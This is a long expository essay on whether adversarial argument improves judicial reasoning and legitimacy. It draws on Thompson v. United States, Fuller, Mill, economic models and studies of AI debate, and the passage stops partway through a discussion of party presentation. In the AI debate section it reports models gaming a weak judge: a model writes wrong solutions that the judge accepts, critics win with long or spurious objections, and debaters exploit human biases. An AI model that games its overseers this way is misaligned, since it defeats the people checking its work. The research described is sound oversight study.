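# Adversarial argument as a source of the quality and legitimacy of judicial reasons, and whether AI developers' rule-making could have the same discipline

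## What does it mean to say that opposing argument improves judicial reasons?

Adversarial argument is argument between people who want opposite results, addressed to someone who must choose between them. Courts in the English and American tradition decide most contested cases this way. Each side argues its case and attacks the other's, the judges listen and ask questions, and in appeals of any importance they usually publish an explanation of the result. Lawyers and philosophers have claimed that this practice improves the explanation, because judges who face a determined opponent make fewer mistakes and leave fewer gaps in their reasoning. They have also claimed that it gives the losing side more reason to accept the ruling. Each claim needs its own evidence, though people easily confuse the two. Both claims now bear on companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which write rules for artificial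 intelligence (AI) systems and publish reasons for them without anything like a court hearing.

### One appeal, from the briefs to the opinion

Patrick Thompson, a former Chicago alderman, took out three loans from one bank: $110,000 in 2011, $20,000 in 2013 and $89,000 in 2014. The bank failed in 2017, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures bank deposits, took over the debt. When a collection firm working for the FDIC billed him for $269,120.58, including interest, Thompson called to dispute the figure and said he had borrowed $110,000, which was the amount of the first loan alone. Prosecutors charged him under Section 1014 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to make "any false statement" to influence the FDIC, and a jury convicted him. The trial judge and then the regional appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that the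 law covers misleading statements as well as false ones.

The US Supreme Court agreed to hear his appeal, and each side filed a brief, a written argument addressed to the court. Gair and Banner (2025), in *Brief for Petitioner*, argued for Thompson that the statute covered only false statements, because Congress had written "false" there and "false or misleading" in many other statutes. Prelogar, Argentieri and colleagues, in *Brief for the United States*, answered that ordinary people call a half-truth false when it is presented as the whole truth. For example, a driver who admits to "just one cocktail" but doesn't mention four glasses of wine has told the police officer something false. They also cited *Kay*, a 1938 case in which the Supreme Court had described an earlier version of the statute as protecting against "false and misleading" representations.

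The two sides also told somewhat different stories. Thompson's lawyers described a confused man, and quoted an FDIC contractor who did not think Thompson realised how much he owed. The government's lawyers pointed out that he had put the debt at $249,050 in two loan applications in 2016, and in early 2017 had filed a tax document in an envelope on which he wrote almost exactly that figure. Thompson's lawyers had left those papers out of their account of the facts.

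Gair and Banner (2025) also had the last written word. In *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, they accused the government of changing its position. When it opposed Supreme Court review, the government had defended the view that Section 1014 reaches misleading statements, but now it maintained that "misleading" and "false" are synonyms. Going through the government's examples, Gair and Banner argued that the driver's statement is false because of the word "just". They also argued that a child who empties the jar and says she ate one cookie has said something false if her mother had accused her of eating them all, but something merely misleading if she raised the subject herself. This argument required them to concede that context matters, and that Thompson's words would have been false if he had been answering the question "did you borrow $269,000?"

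The court heard oral argument on 14 January 2025 and ruled 9–0 on 21 March, according to SCOTUSblog's *Thompson v. United States*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion, which FindLaw's *Thompson v. United States* prints with two shorter ones. Much of it replies directly to the government's brief, citing page numbers. The government had relied on the word "any", and Roberts replied that a law about "any Ford owner" still applies only to people who own a Ford. The government had also cited dictionaries and a thesaurus, and he replied that they show an overlap between "false" and "misleading", which nobody doubted. In *Kay*, he wrote, "mislead" nearly always describes what the speaker intended, and the statements in question were false anyway. He also used an admission by the government's lawyer, who had agreed at the hearing that a tennis player who says she "won the championship" may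 be telling the truth and misleading people if her opponent forfeited. That admission weakened the government's claim that the two words are synonyms.

Thompson's side also influenced the opinion. Roberts listed eleven older provisions that Congress had merged into Section 1014, all of which used "false" and none "misleading", and contrasted them with three statutes from the same period that used both words. Gair and Banner had cited all fourteen in their opening brief. Roberts also held Thompson to his concession about context. Neither lower court had decided whether the statements were false in context, so the Supreme Court sent that question back to the appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreeing with the result, added that the jury had been asked only about false statements, so there was little left to do except uphold the verdict.

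A reader can trace particular sentences in the opinion to an opponent who forced them or a party who supplied them, and in practice the claim about quality means roughly that. This doesn't prove that the briefs made the opinion better, because nobody can read the opinion Roberts would have written without them, and his own staff might well have found the fourteen statutes.

### Who argues, who decides, and what counts as a good answer

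In an adversarial system, opposing parties gather the evidence and arguments, and a neutral judge decides between them. Freedman, in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, describes that judge as "impartial and relatively passive", and adds that in the United States the term "adversary system" has also come to stand for a set of individual rights. In an inquisitorial system, the judge leads the inquiry into facts and law. Real courts fall between the two. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), who compared the two systems experimentally in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, note that inquisitorial courts have also made substantial use of lawyers. They treat the German criminal courts of their day as a mixture, in which the defence lawyer works for the client but the prosecutor is less partisan than an American one.

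Judicial reasons are the written explanation that a court gives for its decision. Their quality, as the word is used here, is a matter of how accurate, complete and well argued they are, and whether they meet the strongest opposing case. Legitimacy is something else: the right of a decision-maker to have its decisions accepted, even by those who think them wrong. (Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that it has this right, and they may be mistaken about that in either direction.)

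A court can interpret a statute correctly without having authority over a case, or have that authority and get the statute wrong. Thompson's case includes both. In 2013 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for a neighbouring group of states, read Section 1014 the way all nine justices would twelve years later. But its reading did not bind the Illinois court that tried Thompson. The trial judge acknowledged that Thompson's argument "would have more traction" in the Sixth Circuit, and then ruled against him.

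The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, had the authority to decide Thompson's appeal, but its reasons were poor on the point that mattered. Its judges wrote that they need not consider whether his statements were literally true, because they had already held in an earlier case that the statute covered misleading statements. Judges have good grounds for following precedent, since reopening every question in every case would be intolerable. But by relying only on the earlier decision, they did not explain to Thompson why "false" should cover what he said. Their ruling still bound him until the Supreme Court set it aside.

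### Fuller's theory of adjudication

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, made the best-known attempt to show that reasoned argument is part of what makes something a court. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller 1978) begins by rejecting the judge as the starting point for defining a court, because livestock judges at fairs and baseball umpires also judge impartially without running anything like one. For Fuller, the difference is that a court guarantees the parties a chance to present evidence and argue their case. A livestock judge may choose to listen to the owner of a losing cow, but the owner has no such guarantee.

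He therefore starts from the affected person's side, and treats adjudication as the process in which that person takes part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments, with an institution that guarantees the opportunity to do so. The office of judge and the duty of impartiality follow from this, because arguments need someone to hear them and a hearing means little before a judge who has already taken a side. The guarantee also separates adjudication from an election. A campaigner may put excellent arguments to the voters, but a judge who sleeps through counsel's argument has broken a duty, while a voter who falls asleep in front of the television has not.

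Fuller argues that judicial decisions carry a "burden of rationality" that bargains and elections do not. Two farmers who swap potatoes for onions don't have to defend the trade on general grounds, because it suited them both. An election result stands because a majority wanted it. People take part in these processes by agreeing or voting, and their participation keeps its meaning even if the outcome has no rational defence. A litigant can contribute only arguments, so their participation is a farce if the decision makes no pretence of responding to reason. Fuller reaches the same conclusion from the notion of a right. Someone who says "give me that" may be begging or threatening, but someone who says "I have a right to it" is appealing to a principle, which others can test.

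Fuller's account of what litigants may demand is hard to fault, but it supports the claim about quality less than it may seem to. He shows that a court that invites argument must give a decision that at least purports to respond to it. He does not show that the decision will be better than one an intelligent official would have reached alone, and a judge could satisfy the "pretence" with a few decorative paragraphs.

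Fuller supports that further step with a different argument, about psychology. Someone who must both investigate and decide a case needs a working theory early on, if only to know what to look for next. The investigator sees a familiar pattern and labels the case accordingly, and the label then shapes what seems worth pursuing. Even an honest investigator working alone therefore settles on a theory too soon. Two advocates, each with a reason to defend a different reading of the facts, keep the question open until the judge has heard the strongest case for both. This is a claim about how people behave, so experiments, unlike philosophical analysis, can count for or against it. An obvious objection is that each advocate settles on a theory even earlier than a lone investigator would, and is paid to keep defending it.

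Fuller also considered what courts cannot do well. He called some problems "polycentric", meaning that every part of the answer affects every other part. One of his examples is a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares". A museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so there is no single issue for the two sides to argue about. Setting wages and prices is harder. A court that raised the price of aluminium would disturb the markets for dozens of steels and plastics, and a rise of four cents instead of three might affect a different set of people, so the court could not say who was entitled to a hearing. Fuller compared this to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension throughout. He thought that nearly every lawsuit is polycentric to some degree, and that the question is when it becomes too polycentric for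 a court to decide. He thought problems past that point call for management or bargaining.

### Hearing the other side

The idea is far older than Fuller. Lawyers know it as the maxim *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". Seneca's Medea gives a version of it when she says that whoever decides without hearing one side has acted unjustly, even if the decision is just. Her claim is about what the judge owes the parties, not whether hearing them improves decisions, and on its face it would hold even if hearings never changed a result.

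The classic source for the argument about quality is *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill observes that everyone admits to being fallible in general, but hardly anyone takes precautions against error in particular cases. Absolute rulers are the worst placed because they are used to deference. Other people do better only on subjects where somebody contradicts them, and are as confident as any prince when everyone around them agrees. Mill concludes, in a line lawyers like to quote, that "He who knows only his own side of the case knows little of that." Such a person may hold a true belief for good reasons, but has no grounds for preferring it to its rival without knowing what can be said against it.

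Mill adds that one must hear opposing arguments from people "who actually believe them" and who will put them at their most persuasive. Learning them from one's own teachers, in the teachers' wording and with the teachers' refutations attached, is not enough. Mill's model is Cicero, a courtroom lawyer who reported studying his adversary's case at least as hard as his own.

Advocates may not need to believe an argument to make it well. Cicero spoke for whoever he was representing, and Prelogar's team would presumably have written a capable brief for Thompson if that had been their job. Advocates do need a stake in winning, but that is not quite the same as conviction. Mill himself allows for substitutes, saying that where important truths have no opponents "it is indispensable to imagine them". An imagined opponent is certainly better than none, but how much weaker it is than a real one matters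 in practice to any organisation that appoints its own critics.

### Five conditions

"Opposing argument improves reasons" is therefore several claims, and an institution can have some of what they require without the rest. The following division of the claims is this report's own, not Fuller's or Mill's, and the report uses it to assess both courts and companies.

1. There is a motivated opponent, someone who gains if the decision-maker's case fails. Without one, the objections that reach the decision-maker are those that its friends happen to think of, and they tend to be the ones with ready answers. It took the prosecution to bring up the envelope.
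2. The opponent has access to the record, meaning the evidence and documents on which the decision will rest. An opponent without it has to guess, and the decision-maker can dismiss the guess as uninformed. Thompson's lawyers could quote a recorded phone call and the contractors' testimony.
3. The decision-maker has a duty to answer: an obligation to respond in its reasons to the serious arguments made against its decision. Where this is missing, the opponent may speak for as long as it likes and the written reasons may read as though nobody had spoken.
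4. Argument and answer are both published. If only the answer is public, the decision-maker can reply to a feebler objection than the one it received, and only the objector will know. Anyone can open the government's brief at the page on synonyms and judge whether Roberts met the point.
5. Not answering has a cost. A duty that costs nothing to ignore is a courtesy. For the Seventh Circuit the cost was that a higher court undid its judgment. The Supreme Court has no court above it, so whatever cost it bears must come from somewhere else, such as a colleague's published disagreement or a later court that declines to follow it.

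The conditions depend on one another. Without a motivated opponent, few people read the published documents closely, and a motivated opponent who cannot see the record mostly raises unhelpful objections. But a decision-maker may not need all five conditions. An inquisitorial court may have weaker partisans and still publish its reasons subject to review by a court of appeal, and those reasons are not necessarily worse. The list also mainly concerns the quality of reasons. A losing party might accept a ruling because of the hearing, or because of who appointed the judge, without reading the reasons.

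AI developers' rule-making here means the writing of two sorts of document. A behaviour document is a developer's published statement of how its AI models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. These companies can be compared with courts because they set terms that bind a great many people, are unelected, and give reasons for what they decide. The comparison is loose, because a rule about when a model should refuse a request doesn't decide the case of a single person like Thompson. It affects users, bystanders and rival businesses in different ways, and a small change of wording can alter who gains and who loses. Such a rule seems much more like Fuller's aluminium price than a dispute over one phone call, and by his test it is work for managers. Managers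 can still owe people answers, as US government agencies do when they make rules that affect many groups at once. The agencies have to publish their proposals and respond to significant objections before the rules take effect.

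## Do opposing advocates help a judge reach the right answer?

Fuller thought two advocates would stop a judge from settling on a theory too soon. Economists ask whether a judge will learn what she needs to know when everyone who could tell her has something to gain by leaving things out. Psychologists and, more recently, AI researchers have run experiments on questions with known answers, so they can count how often the judge is right. Researchers can score accuracy this way, but not the other qualities that make judicial reasons good.

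### What rivals disclose

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties can withhold facts but can't invent them, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they show her.

For example, a homeowner sues a builder over a leaking roof. With no evidence either way, a fair award would be $50,000. Four provable facts would change that. Rain ruined a ceiling, which adds $30,000, and the builder ignored a warning, which adds $10,000. But the homeowner waited months before reporting the leak, which subtracts $20,000, and some of the beams were already rotten when the builder arrived, which subtracts $25,000. A judge who knew all four facts would award $45,000.

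If only the homeowner speaks, he will mention the ceiling and the warning, and a trusting judge will award 90. If only the builder speaks, she will award 5. When both speak, all four facts come out and she adds them up to reach 45, although neither party wanted her to know all four. The same reasoning holds for other numbers. If the award is above 45, the builder has a reason to prove whatever is missing, and if it is below 45, the homeowner does, so a wrong award cannot last. Thompson's prosecutors had the same motive for bringing up his envelope.

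The encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom* lists three conditions. The parties must be equally well informed, both must have evidence that proves the truth, and at least one must prefer the decision that even a naive judge would reach with full information. If the builder never learned about the rotten beams, or could not afford an engineer to prove their condition, the judge would award 70.

Milgrom and Roberts also found that a sophisticated judge may not need the competition. Suppose that only the homeowner speaks, but the judge knows that he is holding back two more facts and that each could be worth as much as 25 to the builder. She can assume the worst about both and award 40. This gives the homeowner a reason to admit the delay without an opponent there to raise it, because the delay is worth only 20 to the builder and admitting it raises the award to 45. However, the judge has to know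 what sort of facts might exist, who has them and what each party wants, and in an unfamiliar field she often won't.

Neither method protects people who are not parties to the case. Suppose the homeowner and the builder had agreed to a cheap design that sends rainwater into a neighbour's cellar. A judge who knew this would order each of them to pay the neighbour 20. The homeowner would keep 25 instead of 45, and the builder would pay 65 instead of 45, so neither has any reason to mention the cellar. The judge awards the homeowner 45, which is fair between the two of them but leaves the neighbour with nothing. More skilful advocates, or advocates more hostile to each other, would not help the neighbour. To protect him, the judge would need either an advocate for him or a reason to ask about the drains herself.

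### Who does the digging

In the roof case the parties already have their facts, but often someone has to find them. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked in *Advocates* whether a court should send one neutral investigator or two partisans. Their argument is easiest to follow in a simplified version with round numbers.

Suppose there might be one useful fact on each side. Searching for either costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If only one fact turns up, the decision moves toward that side. If both turn up, they cancel out and the decision stays where it started, as it would if nobody had found anything. Suppose also that the court can base payment only on the decision, perhaps because it can't observe how hard anyone has looked.

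Now suppose a single investigator, who must hand over whatever he finds, gets a bonus when the decision moves. The decision moves half the time whether he searches on one side or both, because when he searches on both, a quarter of the time he finds both facts and they cancel. The second search costs him 1 and doesn't raise his chance of a bonus, so he skips it. A bonus for leaving the decision unchanged would be worse, since he could collect it without searching.

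Two advocates don't have this problem. Suppose the court promises each of them 4 if the decision moves her way. An advocate who searches has a one-in-four chance of succeeding while her opponent fails, so she earns 1 on average, which just covers her costs. If she doesn't search, she never wins. The court therefore gets both searches for an average of 2. If facts are harder to find, and a search succeeds only one time in four, a large enough bonus can induce a lone investigator to search on both sides, but it costs the court 3 on average, while two advocates still cost 2.

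How far this applies to real courts depends mostly on the assumption about pay. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, point out that Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker commit to payments based on the outcome. A salaried magistrate may search both sides out of professional pride, or because a superior will read the file. *Partisan Advocates* relaxes the assumption by letting the decision-maker pay for the information itself, and partisans still cost less than impartial agents. But when Kartik and colleagues drop the committed payments and let experts conceal what they find, an opponent can make each expert search less, and a decision-maker may do better with one biased expert than with two.

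Opposing advocates can help a judge even when they don't know more than the judge. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin found that, in his model, the adversarial procedure is strictly better even when an arbitrator who investigates alone would be, on average, as well informed as the two parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, because an arbitrator who hears both sides can count missing evidence against the party that was more likely to have had it.

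### Experiments with human judges

Fuller's psychological claim was the first of these ideas to be tested in a laboratory. In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*, Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) led some participants to expect a particular verdict before the evidence began. Then either two people presented the facts, one for each side, or one person presented all of them. The expectation influenced the final verdict significantly less when there were two presenters. This only partly supports Fuller, because he worried about a judge who both investigates and decides, while the experiment used a single presenter to represent the inquisitorial system and nobody investigated.

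The same team's 1973 experiment did look at investigation. Law students acting as lawyers bought facts about a case. When the early facts went against their client, students in the adversarial role searched harder than those in the neutral one, roughly as Dewatripont and Tirole later predicted. But the extra searching for the weaker side made the case look closer than it was.

Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) compared two procedures in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*. In the adversarial version, two parties controlled all the evidence and a referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses with a stake in the outcome. One party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and knew a fact that discredited his case. When he alone knew it, the inquisitorial referee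 uncovered more and decided more accurately. When the experimenters gave his opponent, "Mr. Right", a clue about the hidden fact, the adversarial version did better on both counts.

This is close to what Milgrom and Roberts's work suggests, and it supports the condition that an opponent needs access to the record.

Block and Parker (2004) then looked at the trials in which the decisive fact never came out. Inquisitorial judges were more accurate in these trials, although Shin's theory implies that adversarial judges should do better when one party knows more than the other. Adversarial judges also tended to split the disputed sum evenly. That is understandable when both parties sound confident, but it gives a party with a hopeless case a reason to keep arguing. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) found more support for adversarial argument in *Competition in the Courtroom*, where rivalry between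 two expert witnesses led both to tell the truth and improved the jurors' decisions.

### Judging other people's arguments

The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer a reason why opposing advocates might help a judge despite being partial. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and evaluating others' attempts to persuade. People producing arguments look for support for what they already think, and stop at the first thing that sounds good enough. They are much more demanding when they evaluate someone else's arguments, especially ones they disagree with.

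Trouche and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Participants solved logic problems and explained their answers. They later evaluated explanations presented as other people's, though one was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when it was bad.

On this theory, an adversarial trial divides labour sensibly. The lawyers produce arguments, which people do one-sidedly even when told not to, and the judge evaluates them, which people do fairly well. But a judge who justifies a decision after reaching it is also producing arguments, and people do that lazily. The theory therefore supports hearing both sides before the decision more than it supports trusting the reasons the judge writes afterwards. It also doesn't imply that the advocates will learn anything. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025),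 a review of the psychology of adversarial procedure, suggests that playing a partisan role skews how legal actors interpret the evidence, so they come to believe the case they were hired to make.

### AI systems that argue before a weaker judge

AI researchers have a practical reason to study adversarial argument, because supervisors can't easily check the answers of a system that knows more than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) that two systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. The experiments that followed are about the best available tests of advocacy in general, because researchers can run the same dispute with and without an opponent.

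In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge questions about ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about. Roughly half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. In the basic version, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite answers in three turns of up to 100 words each, and the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison called consultancy, one copy argued for a single answer, right or wrong, and the judge could question it. There was no real change in accuracy, which went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

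The rise of 16 points somewhat overstates the benefit of debate. Judges in the debates started out below chance, and confusion alone would have moved their accuracy towards 50%. The final score is more informative, and it shows that people who had heard both sides were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Combining the verdicts of several judges helped. Groups reached 65.3% when Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, but letting judges discuss the case after the debate added nothing.

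Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They asked people to assess factual claims about COVID-19, on which many had firm opinions. Debate improved participants' accuracy by 6.9% overall, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%.

Results are more mixed when the judge is itself an AI model. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 (a drop that could be chance) and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain why. In its experiments, a strong model solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution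 was correct. Adding the critic improved results in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that counts right and wrong solutions equally, and made no difference in the other two.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad, and the judge treated the criticism as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the models that benefited were also the more capable ones. Still, a trial lawyer would expect an opponent to add little if they notice no more than the judge does, or if the judge merely notes that the parties disagree.

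The effect of training debaters against the judge for a long time is less clear. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solution. Without an opponent, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When training also included a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, while a version trained on the true answers reached 77.3%.

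However, this worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the criticism. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem because length impressed the judge. They found that limits of up to 150 words kept the contest balanced but cut off criticism that needed more room. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

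In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, against 60% without the debate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, tried a wider range of tasks and found that debate did not consistently beat a judge working alone when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Much of the early success therefore came from disclosure of the kind Milgrom and Roberts described, with each side quoting the passages that the other would rather leave out. In later work on code and logic problems, the judge could see the problems too, so the improvement came from argument alone.

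### Money, selection and rhetoric

Critics of adversarial justice have long complained that the better-funded side wins, and economic research largely supports them. *Information gatekeepers* models two opponents who pay to gather public evidence. If evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side gathers less and the other gathers more, which compounds the handicap. Laboratory volunteers behaved much as the model predicts. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that adversarial trials always achieve a given level of justice at lower social cost. But it adds that an inquisitorial system may still be better, because the state controls what everyone spends, whereas private wealth limits what an adversarial party can do. A court could respond by paying for the poorer side's lawyer or by asking more questions itself.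 Both measures seem worthwhile, even though they compromise the pure adversarial model.

Even equally rich opponents can spend too much. *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, by Parisi, models a lawsuit as a contest in which each side chooses its effort in response to the other's, and places adversarial and inquisitorial systems at opposite ends of a continuous scale. In the simplest such contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two equal sides fighting over $100 will each spend $25, half the prize in total, and each still has an even chance of winning. If the judge's own inquiry settles the case half the time, each side spends only $12.50. This calculation counts all the spending as waste, although some of it pays for finding facts that nobody would otherwise have found. Past some point, however, more spending mostly buys repetition. Elasky and colleagues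 found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit of a debate and that the rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

Advocates also choose which evidence to show. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that hears only the most favourable evidence from each side with an idealised neutral investigator who averages all the evidence. Suppose five surveyors value some damage at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 90. The neutral average is 56. If each party calls only the surveyor it likes best, the judge hears 40 and 90, and splitting the difference gives 65. Had the highest estimate been 60, both methods would have given 50, because opposite exaggerations cancel when the evidence is symmetrical. Kobayashi and Froeb conclude that neither system is always better, since the parties have better information but the investigator is neutral.

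Parties may also distort the evidence. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet assume that parties can misrepresent evidence at a cost, and find that the two never both testify. A party with much stronger evidence testifies, and in a close case neither does. Emons and Fluet also give conditions under which the adversarial system is better and others under which the inquisitorial system is, so the possibility of distortion doesn't by itself show that a judge is better off without advocates.

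The most worrying possibility is that a judge hears all the arguments and still sides with the better talker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most debates, one side presented its case in a style designed to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, and sometimes that side was accusing the innocent suspect. The style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, although the underlying evidence was the same. Speaking first had a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

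Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the technique had already swayed at least one AI model, so 8.6 points may be more than an ordinary clever speaker would gain. There is also some evidence that judges can resist the technique. Those who correctly identified which side was using it chose that side less often than other judges did, though only 30% did so. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the rest. They may simply have been more careful readers, but it would be easy to test whether telling judges to look for such evidence makes them more accurate.

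### Questions without an answer key

Most of this evidence comes from questions that have a known answer, such as who the culprit was or whether a program runs correctly. Courts decide questions like that, and opposing argument seems to help with them when both sides know the facts and the judge checks what she hears. But the lawyers in Thompson's appeal disagreed about whether a law against false statements covers misleading ones, and that question has no known answer.

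The economic models don't fill the gap. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the right decision is the one the judge would make if she knew all the facts. If she thinks ruined ceilings deserve no compensation, two excellent advocates will give her every fact about the ceiling and she will still make a decision that the homeowner thinks is wrong. The models don't include the possibility that advocates might persuade her to change her standards.

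*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier paper by Carro's group, tested AI debate on subjective questions. The researchers first recorded which positions the models already held. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that suited the judge's described personality, even if it contradicted their prior position. They were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, which fits Mill's preference for advocates who mean what they say. Yet in side-by-side comparisons, the arguments that went against the models' beliefs were rated higher for quality, particularly for clarity and relevance. Because the questions had no answer key, the researchers could not check whether the more persuasive arguments or the better-rated ones led judges to the truth.

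## Why do courts want real opponents who frame the dispute themselves?

In the experiments on debate, researchers chose the question and made sure that somebody argued each side. Judges have to work with the disputes that people bring them, and those people may miss their own best argument or may not really disagree. American courts deal with this through two rules. The principle of party presentation leaves the choice of issues and arguments to the parties rather than the court. The rule of standing requires a person who sues to have a concrete injury that a court can remedy. Judges defend both rules partly by claiming that they improve argument.

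### Three courts that raised their own points

Michael Greenlaw belonged to a gang that sold crack cocaine in Minneapolis. A judge sentenced him to 442 months in prison, including 10 years for his second conviction for carrying a gun in connection with these crimes. The statute required at least 25 years for that conviction. The prosecutors objected at the time but chose not to appeal. Greenlaw did appeal, because he thought his sentence was too long. The prosecutors mentioned the mistake to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, only to show that he had little to complain about. The court rejected all his arguments and then, on its own initiative, ordered the extra 15 years.

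The Supreme Court set that order aside in *Greenlaw v. United States* (2008). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg relied on an old rule that an appeals court may not improve the position of a party that hasn't appealed. One of her reasons was that the rule gives the other side fair warning. If the prosecutors had appealed, Greenlaw would have learned early that he was risking 15 years, and he could have changed his arguments or offered to drop his appeal if they dropped theirs. Instead, he had no warning until the judges ruled. Congress had also let only senior Justice Department officials decide whether to seek a higher sentence on appeal, and Ginsburg didn't think judges should make that decision for them.

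Evelyn Sineneng-Smith ran an immigration consultancy in California. She charged each client $6,800 to apply for a route to legal residence, though she knew the clients had missed the deadline, and she collected more than $3.3 million. A jury convicted her under a law against encouraging people to live in the United States illegally. On appeal to the Ninth Circuit, she argued that the law didn't cover what she had done, that it was too vague, and that it violated her own rights to free speech and to petition the government.

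After hearing Sineneng-Smith's appeal, the Ninth Circuit judges invited three outside organisations to address questions the judges had written themselves. One was whether the law was "overbroad", meaning that it might punish a great deal of other people's lawful speech. At the second hearing, the judges gave the organisations 20 minutes and Sineneng-Smith's lawyer 10. They then struck the law down as overbroad.

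In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), Justice Ginsburg, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, called this a "radical transformation" of the case and sent it back. The Ninth Circuit had let both parties answer the outside briefs, and Sineneng-Smith's lawyer had simply adopted the argument in those briefs. Ginsburg still objected that judges had taken over the appeal of a defendant who had competent lawyers and a different theory of her case.

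Maryland had no such chance in the case that became the Supreme Court's *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025). A jury there had convicted Jeremiah Sweeney of murder. One juror had visited the scene on his own and told the others about it, so the judge, with the lawyers' agreement, dismissed him and continued with eleven jurors. Sweeney later argued in federal court that his lawyer should have asked to question the remaining jurors. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial on a different ground, a "combination of extraordinary failures from juror to judge to attorney". Sweeney had never made that claim. If he had, Maryland might have replied, for instance, that he had not first raised it in the state courts, as prisoners normally must before a federal court will help them. The Supreme Court reversed in an unsigned opinion, with no recorded dissent.

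What happened to Greenlaw and to Maryland is hard to defend. The ruling in Sineneng-Smith's case needs some further justification, since everyone there had a say. Part of the justification is that lawyers usually know more about their cases than judges do. Fuller's worry about investigators who settle on a theory too soon also applies to judges who think of an argument, recruit people to make it and then rule on it. Evidence for such an argument is also likely to be thin. Sineneng-Smith's trial was about what she did for paying clients, so it produced few facts about the activists, clergy and grandmothers whose speech the overbreadth argument was meant to protect.

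Later events only weakly support this justification. When the case came back, the Ninth Circuit upheld Sineneng-Smith's convictions. But another defendant, Helaman Hansen, did argue that the law was overbroad, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit struck it down again. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2023 after reading the law more narrowly. So the Ninth Circuit gave the same answer whether a party or its own judges raised the question.

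### The case against a strict rule

Critics ask where the rule comes from. Pohlman (2022), in *The Sineneng-Smith Doctrine*, notes that the Supreme Court cited no statute for its power to enforce party presentation, and that neither it nor any federal appeals court had previously thrown out a lower court's decision for violating the principle. Other courts took up the rule, citing the case 134 times within a year. Pohlman is not persuaded that the rule rests on the right to due process or on the Supreme Court's authority over lower courts. The remaining candidates are a special restriction on overbreadth arguments, or an unwritten rule already in force when the Constitution took effect.

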